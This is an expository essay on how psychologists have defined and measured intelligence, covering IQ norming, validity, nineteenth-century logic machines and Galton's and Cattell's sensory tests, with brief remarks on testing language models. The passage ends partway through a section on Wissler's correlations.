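# Intelligence and its tests: how psychologists have defined and measured it in people, and what happens when the tests are given to machines

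## What psychologists mean by intelligence and how a test score is made

In psychology, intelligence is the ability, or set of abilities, that people use to reason, learn, solve problems and deal with new situations. Psychologists cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from behaviour, mainly from performance on tests. They use the word *construct* for any attribute that can only be inferred. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, list anxiety, self-esteem and motivation as other examples from psychology, and energy as an example from physics.

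Intelligence tests came into wide use in the early twentieth century, first in schools and later in armies, clinics and personnel offices. Researchers have since given such tests to computer programs, including, in recent years, language models, which are AI systems that learn to continue a text by training on large amounts of it. Developers then usually train these models further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A machine's score is hard to interpret without knowing what a person's score means, and psychologists agree far more about how to calculate a person's score than about what it measures.

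### The main definitions

Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who published the first successful intelligence test with the psychiatrist Théodore Simon in 1905, identified intelligence with judgment. He also called it good sense, practical sense and initiative, and included in it the ability to adapt to circumstances. On this view, a learned person with poor judgment is less intelligent than an untaught person who copes well. The view also ties intelligence to a person's surroundings, since people adapt to particular circumstances. Gignac and Szodorai object that adaptation is too broad a criterion, since human skin adapts to sunlight by tanning and birds adapt to the seasons by migrating, partly on instinct.

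David Wechsler, the American psychologist whose adult scale first appeared in 1939, defined intelligence as an "aggregate or global capacity" to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. The word "aggregate" suggests a test with many different parts and a total score. The definition also requires purpose, so a system that solved puzzles without any aims of its own would meet only part of it. Gignac and Szodorai note that human programmers set the goals of AI systems.

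The definition of intelligence with the most signatories appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) described intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning, and distinguished it from mere "book learning" and "test-taking smarts". The full statement also claims that existing tests, whether they use words or shapes, all measure the same intelligence and measure it well. Gignac and Szodorai object that definitions of this type list examples of intelligence without giving the concept that covers them.

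In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring gave a much shorter definition in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*: "Intelligence is what the tests test." This definition requires no view about judgment, purpose or learning, but it limits intelligence to whatever the tests measure. Psychologists still argue over whether that makes the concept rigorous or empty.

All four definitions come from Europe and the United States. Sternberg and Kaufman's *Human Abilities* (1998) describes others. Chewa adults in Zambia emphasise social responsibility, cooperativeness and obedience when they describe an intelligent person. In Zimbabwe the word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, particularly in social relationships. Conceptions also differed within San Jose, California, where Latino parents tended to stress social competence, while teachers put more weight on cognitive skills.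 The more closely the parents in an ethnic group shared the teachers' conception, the better their children did at school. A psychologist who builds a test has to choose among such conceptions, knowingly or not.

### How far experts have agreed

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* printed a symposium in which leading investigators explained what they thought intelligence was and how it should be measured. Thorndike, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, defined intellect as the power to give "good responses", judged by truth or fact. He doubted that much would be gained by separating it sharply from interest, persistence or knowledge. In the next paper, Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who had revised Binet's test for American use, wrote that he thought the important differences between people lay in the ability to draw out meanings, a much higher ability than sensing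 or simple recall. The German psychologist William Stern had defined intelligence as general adaptability to new problems and conditions, and Terman took up the complaint that this definition gives no way to judge which adaptations are worth more than others.

Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with about two dozen experts. Sternberg and Kaufman compared the two surveys and found that experts still considered the ability to learn and the ability to adapt important 65 years later. The later group added metacognition, the ability to understand and control one's own thinking. The two groups agreed only on broad themes, however. In 1996 Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues pointed out in *Intelligence* that the two dozen theorists in the 1986 survey had given two dozen somewhat different definitions.

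Gottfredson's 1994 statement is the closest psychologists have come to a vote on what intelligence means. It came out of the public dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray about intelligence and social outcomes in America. Gottfredson drafted 25 conclusions, revised them after comments from a few leading researchers, and invited 131 academics to sign the text without changes. By the deadline, 52 had signed and 48 had declined. Only seven of those who declined said that the text did not represent the mainstream; eleven said they did not know enough to judge. Four disputed the idea of general intelligence. These figures are a poor guide to agreement on the definition, however, because each signature covered all 25 conclusions, including contested ones about ethnic groups, and because several people did not sign for fear of the controversy.

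The American Psychological Association responded to the same quarrel by forming a task force of eleven members, three of whom had also signed Gottfredson's statement. Its report, published by Neisser and colleagues in 1996, had the members' unanimous support. The task force concluded that no concept of intelligence "commands universal assent", but it did not consider this a failing, since research rarely begins with agreed definitions. It discussed the testing tradition alongside rival accounts, including Howard Gardner's theory that there are several intelligences, such as musical and bodily ones, and Sternberg's division of intelligence into analytic, creative and practical parts, of which ordinary tests mainly measure the first. Sternberg has since become more sceptical about attempts to define intelligence. In a 2024 article, summarised in Progress Focused's *Why a universal definition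 of intelligence is impossible* (2024), he compares the search for the right definition to the quest for the Holy Grail.

### A definition for people and machines

Gignac and Szodorai have nevertheless tried to write a definition that serves both psychology and computer science. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive [processes]". For artificial intelligence, they keep the maximal capacity and the novel goal but replace the mental processes with computational algorithms. "Maximal" separates what people can do from what they usually do, since people who test well do not always use the ability in daily life. To make the definition measurable, they specify a standardised task, given to every test-taker with the same instructions, and scoring against widely agreed answers.

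The word "novel" distinguishes intelligence from achievement and expertise. Achievement, as Gignac and Szodorai use the term, is what a person has attained in a particular field through instruction or practice, and expertise is mastery after a great deal of it. A bar examination tests achievement, because the candidates have studied for it. An intelligence test should present problems that nobody has prepared for. Gignac and Szodorai's clearest example is digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat after hearing them once, which is about seven for a typical adult. Two college students raised theirs to 68 and 82 digits after some 250 hours of practice, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. Their higher scores reflected practice rather than a tenfold increase in intelligence. Other experiments have found that training on digits does not even improve memory for letters.

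Developers often train AI systems on material that includes the content of the tests. AI researchers call this contamination, and a score obtained this way reflects achievement at best. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in early 2024 that the systems of that time had shown artificial achievement and perhaps expertise, but that the evidence of intelligence was much weaker.

Novelty is harder to define than this suggests. Gignac and Szodorai give a question about the meaning of "ambiguous" as an example of a proper intelligence test item, but people can answer it only if they have already learned the word. Gignac and Szodorai seem to require only that the test-taker has not prepared specifically for the test, which is a matter of degree. An examiner can usually judge how much a schoolchild has prepared, but would need to know what was in the training data to judge this for a system trained on a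 large part of the text on the internet.

### From answers to an IQ

An intelligence test consists of separate questions or puzzles, called items, whatever definition of intelligence it is based on. For a vocabulary item, the test-taker may have to give the meaning of a word. An item from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a nonverbal test, shows a pattern with a gap, and the test-taker chooses the piece that completes it. The raw score is the number of correct answers. It means very little by itself, because 40 right answers out of 60 may be an excellent result on a hard test and a poor one on an easy test.

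The publisher therefore gives the test beforehand to a norm group, a large sample chosen to represent people of a certain age, and calculates the group's mean and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. An examiner can then express any later result as a distance from that mean:

z = (raw score − norm group's mean) / norm group's standard deviation

IQ = 100 + 15z

Suppose the ten-year-olds in the norm group average 34 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 5. A ten-year-old who gets 40 right has a z of (40 − 34) / 5 = 1.2 and an IQ of 100 + 15 × 1.2 = 118. If the scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 88 percent of the norm group scored lower, which places the child at the 88th percentile. Suppose also that twelve-year-olds average 42, with the same standard deviation. A twelve-year-old who gets 40 right has a z of −0.4 and an IQ of 94, which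 is near the 34th percentile.

| Distance from the mean (z) | IQ | Approximate percentile |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 70 | 2nd |
| −1 | 85 | 16th |
| 0 | 100 | 50th |
| +1 | 115 | 84th |
| +2 | 130 | 98th |

The mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions that put about 95 percent of the population between 70 and 130. The name IQ, short for intelligence quotient, comes from an older method, no longer used, that divided a child's mental age by actual age. The larger modern tests, such as Wechsler's, combine several subtests into the overall score but still compare people with a norm group.

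An IQ is thus a person's standing within a group. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that an intelligence test is not like a foot rule or a pair of scales, which can measure soldiers and bricks alike. Someone with an IQ of 120 does not have a fifth more intelligence than someone with 100. A constant IQ does not mean constant ability either. As Neisser and colleagues point out, a child who scores 100 at six and again at eighteen has learned an enormous amount in between, but has stayed at the average for each age. The standard of comparison also changes. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, discusses the Flynn effect, the rise in test performance from one generation to the next. Test developers have to respond by making items harder or recalculating the norms, so the same answers then earn a lower IQ than before.

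### Correlation, reliability and validity

To find out whether a score is useful, psychologists look at how it relates to other measurements, mainly using the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when one set of scores predicts the other perfectly and high scores go with high scores, 0 when there is no linear relation, and negative when high scores on one measure go with low scores on the other. An example with five invented children shows the calculation.

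| Child | Test, first sitting | Test, second sitting | School mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 35 | 60 |
| Ben | 35 | 30 | 50 |
| Carl | 40 | 45 | 65 |
| Dora | 45 | 40 | 55 |
| Emil | 50 | 50 | 70 |

To find r, we convert every number into a z within its own column, multiply each child's two z values, and average the products. For the two sittings the products are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 2, so r is 4 / 5 = 0.8. For the first sitting and the school marks they are 0, 1, 0, −0.5 and 2, so r is 0.5. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that the other predicts, so the first sitting predicts 0.25 of the variation in the marks.

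The figure of 0.8 is an estimate of the test's reliability, the consistency of its scores. Scores on real tests are quite consistent, even over long periods. Neisser and colleagues cite a study by Jones and Bayley in which IQs at age eighteen correlated 0.77 with those at six and 0.89 with those at twelve. Individual scores still changed between twelve and seventeen, by 7.1 points on average and by as much as 18 for some children.

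Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. Chen imagines somebody defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres. A stopwatch would give exact and fairly repeatable results, but they would measure running speed rather than intelligence. The correlation of 0.5 with school marks is limited evidence of validity, because marks are not intelligence either.

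Unfamiliar materials can also make a test less valid. Neisser and colleagues describe an experiment in which Robert Serpell asked Zambian and English children to reproduce patterns in wire, with pencil and paper, and in clay. The Zambian children, who were used to making wire models, did better with wire, the English children did better with pencil and paper, and the groups did equally well with clay. An examiner who had used only paper would have reported a difference in ability. Such a test lacks what psychologists call measurement invariance, the condition that test-takers with the same level of an attribute have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to.

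### Predicting school marks without settling the construct

Boring's definition helps explain how testing could succeed while the theory remained unsettled. He started from repeatable observations: people differ widely in their scores, the differences largely persist when they retake the test or take another one, and children improve with age while roughly keeping their rank. He called the measured capacity intelligence, but only as a narrow starting point "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". The definition was to be extended through correlation, on the reasoning that if test scores correlate with some other performance, that performance depends partly on intelligence as the tests test it.

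Boring thought that each subtest calls on some special ability, such as arithmetic, as well as a common factor. He supposed that the special abilities cancel out when the scores on many subtests are added up. He also mentioned competent army surgeons who had scored low but whose value to the army nobody questioned.

Two years earlier, Terman (1921) had warned in *Intelligence and Its Measurement* against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests of a given scale. Sternberg and Kaufman call Boring's version "empty and circular". The charge has some force, because someone must decide which tests are intelligence tests before the definition can apply, and that decision draws on an earlier idea of what intelligence is. But the charge counts for less against a provisional definition than against a final one. Boring's approach still has defenders. Chen cites a 2014 article by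 van der Maas and colleagues, who base their defense on the positive manifold, the finding that scores on different ability tests all correlate positively.

Psychologists can predict school marks from test scores without first agreeing on what the scores measure. They need only pairs of numbers from many children and a correlation that holds up in new samples. Neisser and colleagues put the correlation between IQ and school grades at about 0.50, as in the invented example, which leaves three quarters of the variation in grades unexplained. They name persistence, interest in school and encouragement at home among the other influences. The correlation could arise because one general ability, which psychologists call g, affects both results, because schooling improves both, or because test designers and teachers set similar tasks. These explanations differ about the construct being measured,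 and the correlation alone is not enough to choose between them. Critics of testing whose views the task force reviewed could therefore accept that scores are stable and predict school achievement, but still deny that they are a sufficient basis for a concept of intelligence.

In 1921 Thorndike advised testers to claim only what a score had been shown to predict. He thought a twelve-year-old's score would predict later book-learning rather accurately, dealings with machines, crops or merchandise less accurately, and success in understanding other people perhaps less accurately still. Later work supports his caution. Ceci and Liker studied men who were expert at betting on harness races and in effect weighed up to seven interacting variables, and found that how well they did this was not correlated with their IQs.

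The correlations found in people have not been established for test-takers who are not human. Boring wrote that an animal learning a maze shows a special ability along with whatever ability is common across tasks, and that nobody may call the maze a test of intelligence until observed correlations establish the connection. Chen raises a similar difficulty about AI systems, which developers can train on one subtest after another so that they score well without the wider abilities that usually accompany such a score in people. The formula will still give such a system a score, such as 130, because it uses only a raw score and the human norms. But the correlation of 0.50 with school grades was found among children, and researchers would have to measure afresh what a score of 130 predicts about a machine.

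## Reasoning as operations on symbols, 1854–1897

Half a century before Binet and Simon published their test, several logicians and philosophers were describing reasoning as operations on signs, meaning words, letters or other marks that stand for something else. If reasoning means combining signs according to rules, a machine might carry out some of the steps. By 1870 the English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons had a machine that did. In France, philosophers and psychologists developed a related account of thought from studying words and mental images, and Binet's first book developed from that account.

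### Boole's algebra

George Boole, a schoolmaster in England and later professor of mathematics in Cork, published his main work on logic, *The Laws of Thought*, in 1854. Logicians at that time concentrated on the syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises, such as "Iron is a metal; all metals are elements; therefore iron is an element." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Boole*, traditional logicians had catalogued the valid forms of such arguments, but Boole supplied general procedures for arguments of any complexity.

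In *The Calculus of Logic*, Boole (1848) used a letter such as x for a class of things. A plus sign combines two classes into one, and multiplication picks out the members of one class that also belong to another. If x is the class of iron things and y the class of metals, xy is the class of things that are both. The number 1 stands for everything under discussion, 0 for nothing, and 1 − x for everything that is not x. These symbols follow almost all the rules of school algebra, plus the rule that xx = x, because picking the metals out of the metals gives the metals again. Among ordinary numbers, only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation.

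With z for the class of elements, and in a slightly simplified notation, the two premises become:

x(1 − y) = 0 (nothing is iron and not a metal)

y(1 − z) = 0 (nothing is a metal and not an element)

Everything either is or is not a metal, so y + (1 − y) = 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Therefore:

x(1 − z) = x(1 − z)y + x(1 − z)(1 − y) = 0 + 0 = 0

The first product contains y(1 − z) and the second contains x(1 − y). The premises make both of these factors 0, so both products are 0. The conclusion follows that nothing is iron without being an element. A reader can check the calculation without knowing what iron is.

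Boole believed he was describing the mind as well as improving logic. *Annotated Logic Chapters from Boole's Algebra of Logic* (Burris, 2022) reprints his chapters on logic with critical notes. In them, Boole defined a sign as an arbitrary mark that has a fixed interpretation and combines with other signs under fixed laws. He argued that signs take the place of the mind's conceptions and operations and so obey the same laws, which means that anyone studying the laws of signs is studying "the manifested laws of reasoning". As evidence, he cited how much the world's languages have in common. He also thought one clear example could establish a law of thought with certainty, while a law of nature needs many observations and remains only probable.

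Burris comments that Boole offered "no significant insight into the workings of the mind". The criticism seems fair, because Boole's examples show that certain inferences are valid but not that people make them this way. His approach also gave future test makers little to work with, because he was looking for laws that hold for every mind, and a test is useful only where people differ.

### Jevons's machine

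Barrett and Connell's *Jevons and the Logic 'Piano'* reports that Jevons considered Boole's work the most important in logic for centuries but thought the system could do without its "mathematical dress". His first book on the subject sold four copies in six months. Jevons set out the method again in *The Substitution of Similars* (1869). The reasoner lists every possible combination of the terms, strikes out those that contradict the premises, and reads off what remains.

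In the syllogism about iron, A stands for iron, B for metal and C for element, and small letters stand for their negatives. Three terms give eight combinations.

| Combination | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | iron, metal, element | remains |
| ABc | iron, metal, not element | premise 2 forbids it |
| AbC | iron, not metal, element | premise 1 forbids it |
| Abc | iron, not metal, not element | premise 1 forbids it |
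| aBC | not iron, metal, element | remains |
| aBc | not iron, metal, not element | premise 2 forbids it |
| abC | not iron, not metal, element | remains |
| abc | not iron, not metal, not element | remains |

Only one combination with A remains, and it contains C, so iron is an element. The only remaining combination with c is abc, so anything that is not an element is neither a metal nor iron. The combination aBC also remains, so a metal need not be iron.

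Jevons liked a story from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus about a dog that follows an animal to a place where three paths meet. The dog smells the first path and then the second, finds no scent, and runs down the third without smelling it, having in effect ruled out two of the three alternatives.

The method quickly becomes tedious because each additional term doubles the number of combinations. Four terms give 16 and ten give 1,024. Jevons first engraved the combinations on a school slate to avoid writing them out each time. He then put them on wooden slips that he could sort on a rack, a device he called a logical abacus. In 1869 a clockmaker in Salford built him a machine with a keyboard, since nicknamed the logic piano, and in January 1870 Jevons demonstrated it to the Royal Society in London. It handled four terms. He had wanted a larger machine, but Barrett and Connell note that it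 would have filled a wall of his office.

To enter "iron is a metal", the operator treats the sentence as the equation A = AB and presses five keys: A, equals, A, B and full stop. The levers then remove from view every combination that contains A without B. The second premise, B = BC, takes another five keys. Eight of the machine's 16 combinations remain: the four in the table, each with and without the unused fourth term.

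Jevons called his working model "a machine capable of reasoning". In his paper for the 1870 demonstration, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *William Stanley Jevons as polymath* (2026), he cited Charles Babbage's calculating engines and remarked that the mind seemed able to create "its own rival in the wheels and levers of an insensible machine". His own machine did less than this suggests, because the operator still had to find a single concise statement that summed up the combinations left at the end. Jevons called this the inverse problem, and *Modern Logic*, an encyclopedia article, notes that he recognised it but did not solve it.

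### Peirce's question

In *Logical Machines* (1887), the American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce compared Jevons's machine with a later one by Allan Marquand. He asked how much of "the business of thinking" a machine could do and how much it must leave to a living mind. He considered this a practical question, and thought that studying it would also help explain reasoning itself.

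He preferred Marquand's design, which needed two key presses for a simple syllogism where Jevons's needed ten movements. But he complained that both machines only listed possible combinations, so the operator still had to find the conclusion. With Jevons's machine, this seemed harder to him than solving the syllogism unaided.

Peirce nevertheless thought that the principle behind such machines was simple and very general. The builder has to reproduce, between parts of the machine, the relation on which the argument depends. Take the argument "if A then B; if B then C; therefore if A then C". If the parts are connected so that event A forces event B, and event B forces event C, then A will bring about C without a direct connection between them. According to Peirce, people do substantially the same when they construct a mental image under certain conditions and observe the result. In this sense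 he called every machine a reasoning machine, including a chemist's apparatus.

He then gave two limits that he thought all machines share. A machine has no initiative. It "cannot find its own problems", and it cannot choose between different possible procedures. Peirce's example was a theorem about ten straight lines in a plane. The premises are few and each inference is very simple, but the proof takes 70 or 80 steps, and he asked how a machine could find its way through them. Even if somebody built one that could, it would do only the kind of thing its builder had planned. Peirce did not regard this as a defect. He wrote that an original machine would be as unwelcome as an original professor would be to the trustees of an American college, since people want machines to do their business for them.

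The other limit is capacity. The machines of Jevons and Marquand handled four letters, whereas a person with a pencil and plenty of paper can always add another. Peirce's comparison is uneven because he gave the person, but not the machine, a pencil and paper. Much of his objection would not apply to a machine that could write down intermediate results and read them back, though it would still lack initiative.

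Peirce was stricter in an undated manuscript, *Reasoning and Instinct*. He held that logical machines do not strictly reason, because they cannot criticise their own work or correct its faults. His two positions are compatible if "reasoning" means only getting from premises to a conclusion in the first, and also checking whether the steps were sound in the second.

In *Logical machines*, Amini (2008) treats Peirce's discussion as an argument against psychologism, the view that the laws of logic are facts about how minds work. If levers can produce a valid conclusion, its validity can hardly depend on anyone's mental processes. That counts against Boole's hope of learning about the mind from the laws of signs. It also makes test results harder to interpret, since a correct answer does not by itself show which process produced it.

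### Words in place of images

Hippolyte Taine, a French historian and critic, approached signs from psychology. In *De l'intelligence* (1870), he took intelligence to mean the faculty of knowing, but added that "faculty", "capacity" and "power" are only convenient names under which psychologists group facts of a certain kind. On this view, intelligence is not an additional thing that causes those facts.

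Taine took his concept of a sign from the eighteenth-century French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac, according to *La Théorie du signe d'Hippolyte Taine* (2007). A mental image is a sign because it stands for something that is not present. A name such as "wheel" is also general, since it fits every possible wheel, and abstract, since it leaves out most of what distinguishes one wheel from another. A name can therefore stand for something we cannot adequately picture. Nobody can picture a polygon with 10,000 sides clearly enough to tell it from one with 9,999, but a geometer can easily reason about both by using their names and definitions.

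Contemporaries did not find much of this new. Thursfield's *Review of De l'Intelligence, by Hippolyte A Taine* praised Taine for making the theories of Alexander Bain, John Stuart Mill and Herbert Spencer accessible to a wider public. *Littérature 3*, a French course text from the Université de Béjaïa, describes as commonplace, for a reader of Condillac and Mill, the idea that general ideas owe their generality to signs. Taine's book is useful as a record of what an educated French reader could take for granted. Jevons also admired Condillac, calling him "that most clear thinker", so he and Taine had at least one source in common.

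Théodule Ribot, a professor at the Collège de France, turned the relation between images and words into a sequence of stages. Ribot, in *The Evolution of General Ideas* (1897), based on lectures from 1895, argued that abstraction begins in perception. A jockey, a veterinary surgeon and a painter looking at the same horse notice different qualities, because each attends to what is useful and neglects the rest. From there Ribot distinguished three periods:

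- In lower abstraction there are no words. Ribot's evidence came from animals, young children and deaf people without schooling.
- In intermediate abstraction words accompany the images and gradually become more important. Here he relied on the history of languages and on reports about peoples he called primitive.
- In higher abstraction words alone remain in consciousness and completely replace the images. His evidence was the development of scientific ideas and classifications.

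Ribot also asked people what came into their minds when they thought of a general idea. Most reported something concrete, but some saw only the printed word, and a smaller group only heard it. He held that even for these people unconscious knowledge supports the word, and he described general ideas as intellectual habits. Ribot thought a word would be an empty sound without the knowledge behind it, whereas a person can follow the rules of Boole's algebra correctly while ignoring what the letters mean.

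### Spencer's alternative

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1855), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer started from living things rather than signs. He treated life as a continuous adjustment of relations inside an organism to relations outside it, and intelligence as a more developed form of the same adjustment. An animal that flinches at a touch is adjusting to an immediate event, while a farmer who stores grain is adjusting to a season that is months away. Spencer considered the farmer's adjustment more intelligent because it covers more time and more complicated circumstances.

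The two views classify some cases differently. Jevons's machine operates on symbols but does not adjust to its surroundings, while an animal without language can adjust very well. Chrysippus's dog qualifies on both views if we accept that it chooses the third path by eliminating alternatives. The people who held these views were much less divided than their definitions were. Taine drew on Spencer, and Ribot and Alfred Espinas translated Spencer's work into French as *Principes de psychologie*.

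Spencer's approach also made intelligence a matter of degree. Oded Zipory, in an essay on the history of the concept, connects the scaling of intellect with Spencer and Charles Darwin. He writes that George Romanes titled his 1882 book *Animal Intelligence* because "reason" suggested an ability that a creature either has or lacks, while "intelligence" could exist at many levels. Philosophers had asked how anyone comes to understand something, but according to Zipory, researchers now began to ask how much better one individual understands than another, which is the question test scores are used to answer.

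### What reached the test makers

The encyclopedia entry *Binet, Alfred* describes Binet as an avid early reader of Mill, and his first book, *La psychologie du raisonnement* (1886), as a fervent defence of associationism, the theory that links between ideas govern the course of thought. Binet began the book with Mill's objection to the syllogism. If "Paul is mortal" is already contained in "all men are mortal", the argument teaches nothing new. Mill's answer was that the real evidence is a series of particular facts, namely that John, Thomas and everyone else of earlier generations have died. Binet thought that Mill was right but had not explained how one particular fact can prove another.

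Binet studied reasoning through perception, where experiments were possible. In one of his examples, a friend who had been studying botany for an examination read the words "verbascum thapsus" on the door of a Paris restaurant, went back to check, and found that the sign said only "bouillon". The word had called up *bouillon blanc*, the common French name of a plant, which had called up the plant's Latin name. Binet inferred that the mind adds images to what the senses deliver, and that these images can be vivid enough to pass for sensations. He concluded that reasoning is an organisation of images that follows from their properties as inevitably as a reflex. He repeated Taine's comparison of the mind to a colony of images, like a body made up of cells, and credited Taine and Francis Galton with establishing what images are.

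Binet soon gave up the claim that association explains everything in the mind. Association could not explain, for instance, why one idea leads to different trains of thought in different circumstances. He still believed that a person's associations and experiences matter to intelligence. His later emphasis on judgment and adaptation is closer to Spencer than to the theory of images, and Spencer's book had been available in French since the 1870s. This makes Spencer's influence plausible but does not prove it. Ribot's book cannot have influenced Binet's early psychology because it appeared eleven years later.

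There is much less to connect Boole or Jevons with intelligence tests. Binet mentions neither of them in his opening chapters, where he dismisses as outdated the idea that conclusions are contained in premises. He could not easily have learned about Boole from Mill, either. Jevons complained in 1869 that he had found "not a single word" in the 1862 edition of Mill's *Logic* to suggest that Mill knew of Boole's books. The resemblance between the logicians' procedures and later test questions is therefore best regarded as a parallel. Historians can, however, trace Boole's influence on computers. Barrett and Connell describe how Claude Shannon, a young American engineer, showed in his master's thesis that Boolean algebra could describe switching circuits.

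The parallel is closest in three kinds of item that later became common. In a number series, such as 3, 6, 12, 24, the test-taker works out the rule and gives the next number, 48. This resembles Jevons's inverse problem, since the results are given and the rule is missing. In a verbal analogy, such as "glove is to hand as shoe is to what?", the test-taker finds a relation between two words and applies it to a third. In sentence completion, which Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced in the 1890s, the test-taker fills in words missing from a text.

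All three consist of marks on paper, and the answer is another mark, but they depend on meaning to different degrees. A person can continue the series with arithmetic alone. The analogy requires some knowledge of gloves and shoes, or at least of how people use the words, and a missing word may depend on almost anything the writer and reader both know. Programs that solve analogies appeared in the 1960s, and at first their programmers supplied the necessary knowledge.

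## Galton's and Cattell's laboratory tests, 1884–1901

Francis Galton, an English scientist and a cousin of Charles Darwin, tried to study ability by measuring bodies and senses. He reasoned that everything people know about the outside world reaches them through the senses, so people with finer senses should have more material for their intellect to work on. If he was right, an examiner could learn a good deal about someone's mind by testing them with weights, whistles and a clock. The American psychologist James McKeen Cattell brought this approach into universities. In 1901 one of Cattell's students published correlations that led many psychologists to abandon it.

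### The laboratory of 1884

Galton opened his Anthropometric Laboratory to measure visitors at the International Health Exhibition in London in 1884. The UCL Legacies of Eugenics project's *Anthropometric Laboratories in the UK and Ireland* puts attendance at the exhibition at four million. Galton (1885) reported in *On the Anthropometric Laboratory at the Late International Health Exhibition* that 9,337 people went through his laboratory, about ninety a day, in a space 36 feet long and 6 feet wide. Visitors paid threepence and wrote down their age, birthplace, occupation and a few other particulars. Each left with a card showing the results of 17 measurements, and Galton kept a copy. He separated parents from their children because older visitors hated to lose to younger ones and kept asking for another try.

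Many of the measurements were physical, such as height, weight, arm span, breathing capacity and strength of grip. To test their senses, visitors read tiny print at increasing distances, picked out the green wools from a row of colours, judged the midpoint of a 15-inch rod, and listened to whistles to find the highest note they could hear. The building was too noisy for a test of faint sounds. Galton also measured the speed of a punch, using a padded rod that visitors had to hit squarely. Many failed to, breaking the rod and hurting their knuckles, even after he replaced it with an oak one. He did not measure reaction time, the delay between a signal and a person's response, in 1884, but he described an instrument for doing so five years later.

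When Galton presented the laboratory to the Anthropological Institute, a member named C. Roberts objected that some of the tests would measure training. He expected a grocer or a post office clerk to judge weights better than other people because they handled them every day. Gignac and Szodorai drew the same distinction much later, between intelligence and achievement. Galton had seen the problem and suggested giving three or more sets of trials. Beginners improve quickly and practised people slowly, so the rate of improvement might show how much practice someone had already had, but he measured the exhibition's visitors only once.

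### Keen senses, ability and heredity

Galton had explained his reasoning a year before the exhibition in *Sensitivity*, a chapter of *Inquiries into Human Faculty* (1883). He defined keen senses as the ability to tell many degrees of a sensation apart, rather than the ability to detect a very faint one. A mechanic with rough thumbs may not feel a light touch but may still be excellent at comparing the pressures he does feel. Galton argued that the more differences people can sense, the more material their judgment and intelligence have to work with.

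Galton's evidence was weak. He wrote that his trials so far had confirmed that sensory discrimination was highest among the "intellectually ablest", but gave no figures. He also described visiting an asylum for people with intellectual disabilities, where he heard that two boys had shown no distress during surgery on their toes. That story is about pain, which he had just treated as separate from discrimination. He thought men had finer senses than women, and argued that merchants would otherwise employ women as piano tuners, tea tasters and wool sorters. He assumed that women were free to enter these trades. When Cattell's laboratory later tested students in New York, the women did better than the men at judging pitch.

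Galton's interest in measurement grew out of his work on heredity. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he had argued that exceptional ability runs in families, and in the 1883 book he introduced the word *eugenics* for improving a population by controlling who has children. He considered energy the most important quality for eugenics to favour, because he believed parents readily pass it on. In the book's chapter *Composite Portraiture*, he superimposed photographs of about two dozen soldiers of the Royal Engineers and took the resulting face as a guide to how the "English race" might be improved. He proposed encouraging people close to this central type to have children and restraining those far from it.

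Family resemblance does not show how much of a quality is inherited, because parents also pass on their food, housing and schooling. In his own book, for example, Galton recalled that he had been taller than most of his fellow students at Cambridge in the early 1840s but was decidedly shorter than the average student there forty years later. He attributed much of the improvement of this kind to better food, warmer clothes and airier bedrooms.

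A eugenic programme needs a way to rank people. Galton presented his exhibition laboratory more modestly, as a way to track the physical development of individuals and of the nation, and he recommended regular measurement in schools. Supporters of eugenics later used intelligence tests to rank people.

### Cattell's ten tests

Cattell worked in Cambridge in the late 1880s, where, according to the University of Cambridge's *Psychometrics 1889*, he had access to equipment from Galton's laboratory. He then moved to the University of Pennsylvania. His *Mental Tests and Measurements* (1890) introduced the term "mental test" and proposed a standard series of ten tests, which took about an hour.

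| Test | What the person did |
|---|---|
| Grip | Squeezed a dynamometer, twice with each hand |
| Speed of movement | Moved the right hand 50 cm as fast as possible |
| Touch | Reported whether two points on the back of the hand felt like one or two |
| Pain | Said when pressure on the forehead began to hurt |
| Weight | Compared a 100-gram box with slightly heavier ones |
| Reaction time | Responded to a sound, with the best of three trials counting |
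| Naming colours | Named ten coloured patches, with the faster of two trials counting |
| Bisecting a line | Marked the middle of a 50 cm rule, once |
| Judging time | Reproduced an interval of ten seconds, once |
| Memory | Repeated a series of consonants after hearing it once |

Cattell arranged the series from the bodily to the "more purely mental", and defended the grip test by saying that nobody can separate bodily from mental energy. He added a longer list of fifty tests for students of experimental psychology, most of them on the senses. He wanted to find out how constant mental processes are and how they depend on one another, and did not say that any of the tests measured intelligence. He also thought people might find their results useful for training or as a sign of disease.

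Galton added comments to the paper, saying that Cattell had hardly mentioned one of the main purposes of measurement, which was to learn a man's general capacities by "sinking shafts, as it were, at a few critical points". To find out which points were worth measuring, he advised comparing the measurements with an independent estimate of the man's powers, ideally from someone who had known him for months or years. Galton was proposing a check on the tests' validity, but no one in Cattell's circle carried it out on a large scale until eleven years later.

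### Wissler's correlations

Cattell had by then moved to Columbia College in New York, where his department tested sixty to seventy first-year students every year. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Correlation of Mental and Physical Tests*, Wissler (1901) analysed the results for about 250 of these men. He used the correlation coefficient, which Karl Pearson had developed from Galton's work on inheritance.

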